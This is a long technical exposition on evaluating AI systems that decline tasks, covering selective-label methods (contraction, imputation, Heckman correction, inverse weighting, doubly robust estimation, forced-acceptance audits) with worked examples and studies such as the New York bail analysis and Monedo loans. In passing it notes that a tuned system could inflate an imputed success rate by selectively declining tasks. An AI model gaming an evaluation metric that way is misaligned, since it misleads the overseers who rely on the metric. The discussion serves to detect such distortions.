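The method simulates a stricter decider by removing some of the cases a lenient decider accepted, so the outcomes of all the remaining cases are already known. Simulating a more lenient decider would mean adding declined cases, whose outcomes would have to be guessed.

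Suppose an operator runs one model at two settings and randomly assigns 10,000 tasks to each. The strict setting accepts 7,000 tasks and fails on 350. The lenient setting accepts 9,000 and fails on 1,250. The operator wants to know whether a new confidence score would choose tasks better than the strict setting does. To match the strict setting's 70% coverage, the operator ranks the lenient setting's 9,000 accepted tasks by the new score and removes the 2,000 that rank worst. If 250 of the remaining 7,000 failed, the new score would produce failures on 2.5% of offered tasks, against 3.5% for the strict setting, and users would get 100 more finished tasks. The 95% margin on that one-point difference is about half a point either way. With only 500 tasks per setting, the margin would be about two points, too wide to show which method is better.

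An evaluator can test a candidate score without running it live. As D'Amour points out, an evaluator can replay an AI system's decision on past cases, which is impossible with a human decider. But the log must contain the features used to compute the score, and a language model that samples its answers may decide differently on a second run.

Contraction can fail when applied to model versions instead of judges, because it assumes that the outcome of an accepted case does not depend on who accepted it. This assumption holds for two settings of one model that differ only in a threshold. If the lenient version were also newer and more capable, its failures would reflect its own skill, and the comparison could not separate better choices about which tasks to accept from better work on those tasks. Even a prompt that encourages the model to accept more tasks might change how it carries them out.

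The lenient setting also limits which rules contraction can test. It accepted 90% of its tasks, so its records cannot show how a rule that accepts 95% would perform. The candidate score, used alone, might also accept some of the 1,000 tasks that the lenient setting declined. Strictly speaking, contraction tests the candidate score only on tasks the lenient setting accepted, so the evaluator should run the score on those 1,000 declined tasks to see how many it would have accepted. If every version declines legal complaints, contraction gives no information about them.

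Random routing also helps with worst-case bounds. The lenient setting's results put the counterfactual success rate of the shared model between 77.5% and 87.5%, a third of the original width. Combining settings that tend to accept different tasks can narrow the range further. Suppose the second setting had instead accepted 7,500 tasks, with 6,200 successes and 1,300 failures. Its results alone would put the rate between 62% and 87%, while the strict setting's results put it between 66.5% and 96.5%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 66.5% and 87%, a range 4.5 points narrower than the second setting's alone. D'Amour describes a result of this kind by Ben-Michael and colleagues and notes that it improves on Lakkaraju's approach of relying on the single most lenient decider.

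*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and treats the problem as one of instrumental variables. An instrument, such as random routing, changes which cases get accepted but doesn't otherwise affect their outcomes. It can support bounds even when deciders use information missing from the log.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses agreement between deciders to fill in missing outcomes. The paper argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail under selective labels, even when the log contains every relevant feature. They can fail, for example, when no decider ever accepts a certain kind of case. If experienced doctors all make the same decision about a certain kind of patient, their agreement is evidence about the likely outcome. Agreement between versions of one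 model is weaker evidence, because the versions may miss the same things or share a refusal policy.

### The New York bail study

The best-known use of variation between deciders is a study of bail in New York City that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. They trained an algorithm on defendants whom judges had released and compared its choices with the judges' choices, using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In a policy simulation, following the algorithm's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time.

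These figures depend on estimates as well as contraction. A policy that reorders all defendants by predicted risk releases some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released.

A second difficulty is that a judge who departs from the algorithm's ranking may not have made a mistake. Judges may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or may notice something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data with a framework by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that allows for both. It models each judge as having accurate beliefs about risk, some private information and personal preferences, and tests whether any such judge could have made the recorded decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the data covered 758,027 decisions, and Rambachan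 found that the decisions of at least 32% of judges could not be explained as expected utility maximization. The data do not show whether the other judges erred.

A model that declines tasks it could probably do may be misjudging its ability, or its operator may have told it to save computing time or avoid certain subjects. The logged reason for each decline helps distinguish between these explanations, but only if it came from the rule that made the decision and not from the model's account afterwards.

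### Filling in the missing outcomes

Most services run one version at a time, so they cannot use contraction. The usual alternative is imputation, which involves training a model on the accepted cases to predict success, applying it to the declined cases, and averaging the recorded and predicted outcomes. If the model predicts that the system would succeed on 70% of the 3,000 declined tasks, the estimated success rate for the invented log is 66.5% + 0.30 × 70%, or 87.5%.

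The error in this estimate equals the share declined times the predictor's average error on declined cases. If the true success rate on those cases is 40%, the predictor is 30 points too high and the estimate is 9 points too high. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) derives a version of this formula for gaps between groups. Suppose a system declines 40% of one group's tasks and 10% of another's, and the predictor is 20 points too optimistic about both. Imputation then inflates the first group's success rate by 8 points and the second's by 2, so 6 points of the apparent difference between them come from the predictor's error. The paper also proves, for three common measures of fairness, that equal results among accepted cases do not guarantee equal results across all cases.

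Valdrighi and his co-authors also warn that an algorithm trained to shrink the estimated gap may do so by exploiting errors in the imputation, without changing the true gap. A developer who tunes an AI system to raise its imputed success rate runs the same risk, because the system could raise that rate by declining tasks on which the predictor is too optimistic. An evaluator can reduce this risk by not using the predictor in tuning.

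Predicting from similar cases is another form of imputation. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) studies judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, where only some Chamber decisions go on to the Grand Chamber. One of the methods it compares gives each Chamber case the outcome of the Grand Chamber case with the most similar text. This works only if similar wording implies a similar ruling. Another method gives more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble Chamber cases. It works only if the decision to appeal depends solely on recorded features, which nobody can verify, according to the paper. Shen and colleagues similarly note that, in medical records, weighting and imputation both depend on measured features to account for the missing outcomes.

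Lenders call imputation *reject inference* and use several versions of it. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest, which labels each rejected applicant a good or bad borrower by comparing their predicted risk with a cutoff. *Parceling* divides rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assigns defaults within each band at a rate the analyst chooses, usually higher than the rate among accepted borrowers in that band. The chosen rate is a form of sensitivity assumption, so parceling is accurate only if the analyst chooses the right rate.

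The Heckman selection model, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, tries to estimate the hidden difference from the data. It uses two equations:

accepted if a + u > 0

outcome = b + v

Here a and b are the parts that the recorded features explain, and u and v are the unrecorded parts. If u and v are unrelated, outcomes are missing at random. If they are related, because whatever made the system accept a task also made the task go well, accepted cases have a favourable v on average. Assuming that u and v follow a joint normal distribution and that u has a standard deviation of 1, that average is

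ρσ × φ(a) / Φ(a)

where ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of v, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The ratio φ(a)/Φ(a) is about 0.1 for a case with a 95% chance of acceptance, 0.5 at 70% and 1.8 at 10%. A task that the system accepted against the odds probably had something unrecorded in its favour. The analyst estimates the first equation, computes the ratio for every accepted case and adds it to the second equation as an extra variable. Its coefficient estimates ρσ, and with it the analyst can correct predictions for the declined cases. A related model, the bivariate probit, handles outcomes that are only success or failure.

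The correction is most credible when some variable affects acceptance without affecting success. An hourly limit on the number of tasks the system may accept could be such a variable, because arriving after the limit is reached doesn't make a task harder. Without one, the estimate of ρσ depends largely on the assumption of a normal distribution, and the accepted cases provide little evidence about whether that assumption holds.

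Kozodoi and colleagues propose a third method, *Bayesian evaluation*. For each rejected applicant, they take a probability of default from an existing score and draw a random outcome with that probability. They combine these outcomes with the real outcomes of accepted applicants, compute the measure of interest, and repeat with new draws until the average stabilizes. The method can estimate measures that depend on how a model ranks all cases, such as AUROC.

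For a plain success rate, Bayesian evaluation adds nothing to ordinary imputation. If the existing score gives the declined tasks an average success probability of 40%, the repeated draws average 78.5%. The small variation between draws could also mislead an evaluator. About 95% of them would fall within about half a point of 78.5%, because they reflect only chance in the individual outcomes and not doubt about the 40%, which could be wrong by 30 points.

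### A test against randomly approved loans

Tests of these methods are rare because they need the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues got some of these outcomes from Monedo, an online lender, which gave them data on 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, each with 2,409 recorded features. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applications, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have turned down. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 39% of the ordinary accepted loans and 66% of the randomly approved ones.

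In their first experiment, the researchers trained a scoring model on accepted loans, estimated its performance in four ways, and compared each estimate with the model's actual performance on the random sample. The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) of these estimates for three measures. AUC is another name for AUROC, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The third measure, in the last column, is the share of bad loans among those the model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

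| How the researchers estimated performance | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 3.56 points |
| Accepted loans, reweighted | 0.128 | 0.035 | 3.15 points |
| Doubly robust estimation | Not available | 0.051 | 11.67 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1.30 points |

An error of 0.123 in AUC is large, since useful scores lie only between 0.5 and 1. Reweighting, which gives more influence to accepted loans that resemble rejected ones, barely helped. Doubly robust estimation, which combines reweighting with predicted outcomes, did worst on both measures it supports. The researchers attribute this partly to the changes needed to make it work with lending data, where rejected applicants have no observed outcome.

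Bayesian evaluation was the most accurate method on every measure, but its estimates can still be far off. In simulations where about 21% of the approved loans were bad, scoring the model on accepted loans put that share at 1.4%. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9. It was less accurate when the simulated lender made some decisions using a feature hidden from the model, but it still outperformed the alternatives.

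The second experiment tested whether inferred outcomes for rejected applicants help to train a better scoring model. An AI developer faces the same question when using accepted tasks to train a predictor of which tasks the system can solve. The gains were modest. A model trained only on accepted loans reached an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample, while parceling, reweighting and the best Heckman-style model all reached between 0.803 and 0.804. A bivariate probit reached only 0.744, which was worse than the model that ignored rejected applicants.

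Treating every rejected applicant as a bad borrower gave the worst result, 0.668. Monedo historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. If those rates apply to the random sample, between 73% and 84% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. Many of the rest would have been good customers, so the assumption was too harsh. An AI developer who labels declined tasks as failures in the training data would likewise teach the system to keep declining them.

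The researchers' own training method reached 0.817 and lowered the share of bad loans among those approved from 23.9% to 22.1%. It excludes the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who resemble accepted ones most closely, because they add little. Of the rest, it labels only those whose outcomes a simple model predicts with high confidence. Labelling all rejected applicants would have removed more of the bias in the training data, but the wrong labels would have reduced accuracy by more than the correction improved it.

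The Heckman approach also did poorly in the simulations when nearly all decisions followed the score. It did better than the researchers' method only when people overrode the score in more than about a fifth of decisions, for reasons not recorded in the data. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so recorded features probably explained most of them. An AI system that accepts tasks by applying a threshold to logged features is similar. An agent that explores a repository before declining is closer to the case with many overrides, so the favourable results from Monedo may not apply to it.

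The financial benefit came mainly from better evaluation. When the researchers used Bayesian evaluation to choose what share of applicants to approve, they estimated a gain of about 8% in profit, or $29.27 per loan. Better training was worth $2.97 per loan. These amounts come from a simulation with an average loan of $375, average interest of 17.33% and half of the money lost on each default. They are hard to reconcile with the paper's largest reported gain from evaluation, 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. The finding that evaluation helped more than training seems more reliable than the amounts.

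Bayesian evaluation needed only the existing scores and the rejected applications, which any lender that keeps its records has. But the researchers needed the 1,967 loans approved at random to show that it worked. Without those loans, they would have had four conflicting estimates and no way to tell which was most accurate.

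## Reweighting logs when acceptance is partly random

Monedo deliberately approved loans at random, but many services already accept some cases by chance. A support agent with an hourly limit takes the conversations that arrive first. An operator may try a lower confidence threshold on a random tenth of its traffic. A language model that samples its answers may decline a request once and accept the same request later. If a system accepts some cases of a kind it usually declines, an evaluator can use them to represent the declined ones.

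*Off-policy evaluation* means using data logged under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. The first rule is the *logging policy* and the second is the *target policy*. Much of the literature concerns recommender systems, which choose one item from thousands. Here the system can only accept or decline, and the target policy for estimating the counterfactual success rate is to accept everything.

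### Inverse probability weighting

Take a second invented log of 10,000 tasks, in which the system accepts routine tasks with probability 0.9 and hard tasks with probability 0.1.

| Task type | Offered | Accepted | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6,000 | 5,400 | 5,130 (95%) | 1/0.9 | 5,700 |
| Hard | 4,000 | 400 | 200 (50%) | 1/0.1 | 2,000 |

The recorded success rate is 5,330 out of 5,800, or 91.9%. But each accepted hard task represents ten offered ones, so the evaluator counts each success on a hard task ten times. The weighted total is 7,700 out of 10,000, or 77%, which is the rate the system would have had if it had accepted every task (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%).

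*Inverse probability weighting* applies this to any log:

estimate = (1/n) × sum over offered cases of (1 − R) × S / p(X)

Here n is the number of offered cases, X is a case's recorded features, and p(X) is its acceptance probability. R is 0 for an accepted case and 1 for a declined one, and S is 1 if the attempt succeeds. Among cases with features x, the average of (1 − R) × S is p(x) × E[S | R = 0, X = x], because a share p(x) of them have R = 0 and the rest contribute nothing. Dividing by p(x) gives the success rate of accepted cases with those features. If outcomes are missing at random, this equals the success rate of all cases with those features, and averaging over every offered case gives E[S], the counterfactual success rate. The division requires p(x) to be above zero, which is the positivity condition.

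The features have to include whatever makes acceptance and success correlated. If the log did not mark tasks as routine or hard, the evaluator would have only the overall acceptance rate of 58% and would give every success the same weight. The estimated success rate would again be 91.9% (5,330 / 0.58 out of 10,000).

With two task types, weighting has no advantage over averaging success by type. It becomes useful when a log has so many features that few cases share the same values. The evaluator can then train a model on all 10,000 cases to predict which ones the system accepts, since the training doesn't require outcomes.

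Weighting can also evaluate a smaller change than accepting everything. For a rule that would accept cases with probability q(X), the evaluator multiplies each success by q(X)/p(X), and each fallback outcome of a declined case by (1 − q(X))/(1 − p(X)). Suppose staff solve 90% of the declined tasks of either type, and the operator is considering accepting half of the hard tasks. The 200 hard successes count five times each, for a total of 1,000. The 3,240 hard tasks that staff solved count 5/9 each, for a total of 1,800. Adding the 5,130 routine successes and the 540 routine tasks that staff solved gives 8,470 finished tasks. The current rule finishes 9,110, so the new rule would finish 640 fewer.

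Rare acceptances make these estimates noisy. The 95% margin of error on the 77% estimate is about 2.8 points, compared with 0.8 points if the system had attempted every task. For this estimate, the log is about as precise as 870 attempts at randomly chosen tasks. If the system accepted only 1% of hard tasks, about 20 successes would have to represent 2,000, and the margin would be nearly 9 points. Evaluators often cap the weights to limit this noise, but a cap introduces bias. With a cap of 50, those 20 successes would count for only 1,000, and the estimate would fall to 67%.

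*Self-normalization*, a gentler remedy, divides the weighted successes by the sum of the weights instead of the number of offered cases. Suppose the system happened to accept 430 hard tasks instead of 400 and succeeded on 215. Plain weighting gives 78.5%. The weights now add up to 10,300 because the system accepted more hard tasks than expected, and dividing by that sum gives 76.2%. The margin shrinks from 2.8 points to about 2.3. Self-normalized estimates also can't exceed 100%, whereas plain weighting would give 111% for a system that accepted ten routine tasks out of ten and succeeded on them all.

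### Cases the system never accepts

Now suppose the system is as skilled as before but never accepts a hard task. The only successes in the log are then 5,130 on routine tasks, and the plain weighted estimate falls from 77% to 57%. The self-normalized estimate rises to 95%, which is 5,700 divided by 6,000.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this problem deficient support. They prove that the bias of plain weighting is the negative of the expected reward from actions that the target policy would take but the logging policy never took. Hard tasks make up 40% of the log and would succeed half the time, so the bias is −0.4 × 0.5, or −20 percentage points. Neither collecting more data nor capping the weights shrinks this bias, because capping reduces only variance.

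As they point out, plain weighting in effect assigns a reward of zero to whatever the log doesn't cover, so the estimate depends on what zero means. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the hard tasks count as failures and the estimate is 57%. If a success scores 0 and a failure −1, the hard tasks count as successes and the estimate is 97%. Self-normalization instead assigns uncovered cases the average reward of the covered ones. In this log, 57% and 97% are also the worst-case bounds for someone who accepts the weighting for routine tasks and knows nothing about hard ones. Evaluators can fall back on such bounds when positivity fails.

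When a developer uses weighted estimates to tune an acceptance rule, the choice of which outcome scores zero can make the tuned rule worse. If failures score −1 and everything else 0, the estimate counts tasks that the old rule never accepted as 0, as if they never failed, so the tuned rule may start accepting them. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which this kind of training can select a rule with an average reward of −0.7 over one with −0.1, even with unlimited data, because the old rule never tried 60% of the worse rule's choices. When they shifted the rewards in one experiment from a 0-to-1 scale to −1-to-0, the rules trained by plain weighting became much worse.

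The weights also provide a check on coverage. The expected average weight across all offered cases, counting declined ones as zero, equals 1 minus the share of the target policy's choices that the log cannot cover. In the log without hard tasks, the average weight is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6, so about 40% of the cases lack support. The check works only if the acceptance probabilities are right. An evaluator who didn't know about task types would estimate a single probability of 0.54, get an average weight of exactly 1, and report 95% with no warning that some cases lack support.

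Positivity may fail in two directions when a router splits requests between a small model and a large one. Choe and colleagues suggest treating each model as a classifier that abstains on the requests the other one handles. If the router sends every easy request to the small model, the log has no results from the large model on easy requests, so an operator who wants to drop the small model can't tell from the log how the large model would handle most of the small model's work.

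Sometimes an operator can recover support by combining logs. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) describes an existing approach that treats a series of changing policies as one random policy. If an operator applied a lenient threshold to a random fifth of its traffic and a strict one to the rest, a task that only the lenient threshold admits had a 0.2 probability of being accepted, even though each threshold was a fixed rule. As with contraction, the model behind both thresholds has to be the same.

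### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting makes no use of what accepted cases reveal about which features predict success. Imputation does, but it ignores how the system chose its cases. *Doubly robust estimation* starts with a prediction for every offered case and uses the weighted errors on accepted cases to correct it:

estimate = (1/n) × sum over offered cases of [ m(X) + (1 − R) / p(X) × (S − m(X)) ]

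where m(X) is the predicted chance of success. Go back to the log in which the system accepted 10% of the hard tasks, and suppose the predictor gives 95% for routine tasks, which is right, and 70% for hard ones, which is 20 points too high. Imputation alone would report 85%. But among the 400 accepted hard tasks, the predictor expected 280 successes and the system had 200. That shortfall of 80, multiplied by ten, removes 800 successes from the total and brings the estimate back to 77%.

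The doubly robust estimate also stays correct when the acceptance probability is wrong, as long as the predictor is right. Using 0.2 for hard tasks instead of 0.1 would lower the plain weighting estimate to 67%, while the doubly robust estimate would stay at 77% because the prediction errors average zero. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 70% and a probability of 0.2, the doubly robust estimate is 81%. The errors multiply, so the estimate is only 4 points too high, which is the 40% share of hard tasks times the 20-point prediction error times one half, because the probability was off by a factor of two. With both parts right, the margin in this example is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for plain weighting.

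Doubly robust estimates do not solve the problem when positivity fails. If the system never accepts a hard task, there are no observed errors on hard tasks to correct the predictor with, so the estimate for those tasks is whatever the predictor extrapolates from routine ones. Sachdeva and colleagues show this by splitting the formula into covered and uncovered actions. In their experiments on learning decision rules, doubly robust estimation did well at first but substantially worse when they gave the predictor fewer input features.

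### Testing the method on abstaining classifiers

Choe and colleagues tested doubly robust estimation on abstaining classifiers. Their evaluator doesn't know how a classifier decides to abstain and has to estimate both p and m from the log. They assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every input has at least a fixed chance ε of getting a prediction. They also assume that the product of the errors in p and m shrinks faster than 1/√n, which flexible machine-learning models can often achieve. To keep those models from fitting noise, the evaluator splits the log into parts, trains the models on all parts but one, applies them to the part left out, and repeats this for each part.

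Their simulation compared two classifiers on 2,000 random points in a square. The researchers labeled each point by which side of a diagonal line it fell on, then flipped 15% of the labels. Classifier A used the correct line and classifier B used a curve. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own boundary and 20% elsewhere. A would have been right on 86% of all points and B on 74%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Among the points each answered, A was right on 86% and B on 81%, so B's abstentions shrank the measured gap by more than half.

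The researchers repeated this 1,000 times and used three methods to compute 95% intervals for the gap. The table shows how wide the intervals were and how often they missed the true value, which should happen 5% of the time.

| Models used to estimate p and m | Imputation only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% missed, width 0 points | 76% missed, width 9 points | 100% missed, width 4 points |
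| Random forest | 64% missed, width 2 points | 14% missed, width 13 points | 5% missed, width 7 points |
| Super learner (a blend of several models) | 91% missed, width 1 point | 3% missed, width 12 points | 5% missed, width 6 points |

Imputation produced narrow intervals in the wrong place. Weighting was reasonably reliable with the super learner, but its intervals were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. The top row matters most to anyone planning such an evaluation with a standard regression. Abstaining near a boundary creates patterns that no linear model of the inputs can represent, so p and m were both wrong, and the doubly robust intervals never contained the true value.

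The amount of randomness also mattered. When the researchers varied ε, the doubly robust intervals were reliable as long as every point had at least a 20% chance of a prediction. Below that, they began to miss the true value too often. The 20% threshold is specific to this simulation, but hard tasks with an acceptance probability of 10% would fall below it.

In a second experiment, they compared image classifiers on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. They measured performance with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. They could run each classifier without abstentions, so they knew the true difference in scores.

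| What differed between the two classifiers | True difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fixed confidence threshold, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
| Only the formula for random abstention | 0 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| The classifier itself | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

The method correctly found no difference in the first two comparisons and a difference in the third. In the first comparison, the stricter classifier accepted 20 percentage points fewer pictures and its recorded score was 0.06 higher, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have preferred it even though it was no better.

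This result offers limited reassurance, because a fixed threshold violates positivity. Choe and colleagues explain that the method worked there because the two classifiers abstained on similar pictures and happened to score similarly on them (0.604 and 0.576), so the errors roughly cancelled. In the third comparison, the true value lies just inside the interval. Each comparison was also run only once, so we can't tell how often the intervals would miss the true value. The researchers estimated p and m from the same internal image features that the classifiers used, which a customer testing a vendor's system would not normally have.

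Ordinary 95% intervals are valid for a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who recalculates one every week and stops when the result looks conclusive will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Choe and colleagues also derive somewhat wider intervals that remain valid in large samples under this kind of monitoring.

### What a fixed threshold reveals

Many systems accept a task if and only if their confidence exceeds a threshold, say 0.8. Weighting then fails for all tasks below the threshold. But tasks with confidences of 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, so which side of the threshold they fall on is nearly random. Economists use this idea in *regression discontinuity designs*.

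Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.80. The system solves 80% of the tasks it accepts with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.82, and staff solve 90% of those with a confidence between 0.78 and 0.80. The system would probably solve about 80% of the tasks just below the threshold too, so lowering it slightly would mean about 10 fewer solved tasks for every 100 newly accepted. This estimate doesn't extend to tasks far below the threshold, such as those with a confidence of 0.3.

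Narita and colleagues extend the idea to rules that depend on many features at once:

1. For each logged case, generate many hypothetical cases with slightly different features, and run the old rule on each.
2. Record the share that the rule accepts. This is the *approximate propensity score*, and it is near 0 or 1 except close to the rule's boundary.
3. Keep the cases with a score strictly between 0 and 1.
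4. Among these, regress the outcome on the decision and the score. The coefficient on the decision estimates the difference between accepting and declining.
5. Apply that difference wherever a new rule would decide differently from the old one.

The evaluator has to be able to rerun the old rule, and "slightly different" needs a clear meaning, which it has for a confidence score or an account balance but not for the text of a prompt.

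The last step requires the gain from accepting a case rather than declining it to be the same for all cases, near the boundary or far from it. That is hard to believe of a system that declines tasks based on confidence, because if it were true, the operator would have no reason to accept some tasks and decline others. Without this assumption, the estimate still holds for cases on the boundary, so the operator can use it to evaluate a small shift of the threshold.

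The paper's simulations test the method when the assumption is true. In the first, a fixed rule handled 99% of 50,000 cases and a randomized test covered the other 1%. Adding the cases near the boundary to the randomized ones reduced the typical error only from 0.118 to between 0.112 and 0.115. In the second, the rule involved no randomness, and the method's error was less than 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a misspecified regression. Neither simulation tested what happens when the difference varies between cases.

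The researchers also applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a rule to recommend coupons for the 80% of targeted new customers with the highest predicted response. Customers in the recommended group spent less than the others, apparently because the rule tended to select people who were unlikely to buy anything. Near the threshold, the recommendation raised spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the researchers used. Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so it needs more than $10 of extra purchases for every dollar of coupons to make a profit, and the estimates ranged from $80 to $134. The researchers conclude that a slightly lower threshold would be profitable. However, the $80 estimate, from the narrowest neighbourhood, had a standard error of $130, so their conclusion depends on the wider neighbourhoods, where customers on the two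 sides of the threshold are less alike.

### Choosing the odds in advance

An operator who controls the lottery can set its odds to make later estimates more precise. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) derives the odds that minimize the error of plain weighting. If the operator knows the target policy and the average rewards, the logging policy should take each action in proportion to the target policy's probability of taking it times the square root of its average reward. In one example, a recommendation succeeds 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, and the target policy shows the better one to a tenth of users. The best logging policy shows it to a quarter, which gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy itself and gives more users the better recommendation during logging.

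The advantage disappears when the target policy is deterministic, because the best way to log data for such a policy is to run it. "Accept everything" is deterministic, so the most precise log for estimating the counterfactual success rate comes from a system that never declines. An operator who wants to protect users by declining some requests can't run such a system.

Another of their results, more useful here, gives an acceptance probability above which including a kind of case is sure to produce a smaller expected squared error than leaving it out. For the 4,000 hard tasks, which succeed half the time, that probability is 1 / (0.5 × 4,001), or about 0.05%. Accepting even three or four hard tasks at random would therefore give a smaller expected squared error than accepting none, although the typical error would still be well over ten points.

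Operators can often accept only a limited number of tasks. In the invented log, the system accepted 5,800. With that number as the limit, the acceptance probabilities that minimize the paper's variance formula are proportional to the square root of each task type's success rate, about 65% for routine tasks and 47% for hard ones. Using them would reduce the margin from 2.8 points to 1.6, but the system would finish about 670 fewer tasks, before counting any that staff complete.

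This allocation gives routine tasks a higher acceptance probability only because plain weighting is noisiest where successes are common. Under doubly robust estimation, the noise comes from outcomes that the predictor fails to predict, and hard tasks have more of those. The same calculation then makes the acceptance probability for hard tasks about 2.3 times as high as for routine ones. Douglas and colleagues leave doubly robust estimation to future work, so an operator should choose an estimator before using their acceptance probabilities.

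If an operator doesn't yet know which rules it will want to evaluate and knows nothing about the rewards, the safest logging policy in the worst case is to take every action equally often. With many actions, this can waste a lot of observations. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations from a policy that favoured promising ones were as informative as 100,000 from a uniform policy. With only two actions, the waste is small. In the invented log, accepting half of all tasks regardless of type would give a margin of 1.9 points, which is better than the margin from the actual lottery, even though the lottery accepted more tasks.

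Using predicted rewards can improve on equal odds, but prediction errors add noise to the final estimate. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling each prediction towards the average, more strongly when the predictions are less reliable.

### When a language model decides while it works

All of these methods except the threshold comparison require outcomes to be missing at random. A language model can violate this condition even when the log contains the full prompt, because the same sampled reasoning may determine both whether it declines and how good its answer is.

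Suppose a model receives 1,000 tasks and has a 50% chance of finding the solution to each. It answers when it finds the solution and declines otherwise, so it accepts about 500 tasks and succeeds on all of them. Every task had an acceptance probability of 0.5, so positivity holds, and the evaluator may have the complete prompt for each. Weighting counts each success twice and gives an estimated success rate of 100%. If the model had to answer every task, and failed whenever it hadn't found the solution, its success rate would be 50%.

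Doubly robust estimation doesn't help. A predictor trained on the accepted tasks predicts success every time, and finds no errors among them to correct. In general, the weighted estimate is too high by the average, over prompts, of

(1 − p) × (success when the model accepts − success it would have had when it declines)

with both success rates taken for the same prompt. If a model accepts 70% of the time, succeeds on 90% of those runs, and would have succeeded on 60% of the others, weighting reports 90% and the true rate is 81%.

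Resampling, which means sending each prompt to the model many times and counting how often it accepts, doesn't remove the bias. In the example, a thousand runs of each prompt would confirm that the acceptance probability is 0.5, but every accepted run would still succeed, so the estimate would still be 100%. Resampling is a good way to estimate the acceptance probability of a single prompt, provided that the model version, files and tools are the same as in the original run. Prompts that the model rarely accepts need many runs, since 20 runs at an acceptance probability of 0.1 will include no acceptance about 12% of the time.

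If the operator resubmitted each declined task until the model accepted it, the model would eventually solve every one, which is what the 100% reflects. Weighting with the full prompt and the right probabilities therefore estimates how well the system would do with unlimited retries. An operator may want to know this if retries use few resources, but it doesn't show how the system would do if it could not decline.

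Making the model deterministic satisfies the missing-at-random condition but violates positivity, because the acceptance probability for each prompt is then either 0 or 1. Logging the quality of the draft answer has a similar effect. If the model declines whenever its draft scores below some threshold, the score fully determines the decision, and the log contains no outcomes for drafts below the threshold.

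The condition is more plausible when the decision to accept is separate from the attempt. A router might read the prompt and accept or decline at random with known odds before the model starts work. An operator can also accept a random sample of the cases the model declined. In both setups, the random draw is unrelated to the model's reasoning on that run. A model that decides in a separate call comes close to this, as long as its reasoning in that call doesn't carry over into the attempt and the log contains everything it saw.

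When the decision and the answer share their reasoning, the weighted estimate is still an upper limit on the true rate, apart from sampling error, if the model's declined runs would have gone no better than its accepted runs on the same prompt. The worst-case lower bound also still applies, so for the model that answers only when it finds the solution, the limits are 50% and 100%.

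## Accepting a random sample of cases the system would have declined

In a *forced-acceptance audit*, an operator randomly selects some declined cases and has the system attempt them anyway in live use. Monedo's randomly approved loans served the same purpose.

Weighting estimated a 100% success rate for the model that answered only the 500 of 1,000 tasks it had solved. An audit can correct this estimate. If the operator makes the model continue with 50 of the tasks it declined, it fails all 50, and the estimate drops to the correct 50%. The model has to continue from the point where it declined. If it starts each task afresh, it will solve about half of the 50, and the estimate will be about 75%, which is the success rate of a system with one retry.

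### Running the audit

1. Let the system decide as usual, and record the intended decline along with everything the system saw.
2. Check the case against a written list of cases that the audit must never touch.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below the sampling probability, have the system attempt the case. Otherwise let the decline stand.
5. Log the sampling probability, the intended decision and the actual one.
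6. Wait for the outcome, and grade it by the same standard as ordinary accepted cases.
7. Weight each result by one over its sampling probability.

In the invented log of 10,000 tasks, a sampling probability of 10% selects about 300 of the 3,000 declined tasks. Suppose it selects exactly 300 and the system succeeds on 120, or 40%. Each sampled task represents ten declined tasks, so the system would have succeeded on about 1,200 of the 3,000. Adding the 6,650 recorded successes gives 7,850 out of 10,000, an estimated success rate of 78.5%.

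The 95% margin of error on the 40% figure is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 300), or 5.5 percentage points. Declined tasks make up 30% of the log, so the margin on the overall rate is 0.30 × 5.5, or about 1.7 points. Based on the log alone, the overall rate could have been anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

| Declined tasks audited | Margin on declined tasks | Margin on the overall rate | Failed attempts to expect |
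|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points | 4.1 points | 30 |
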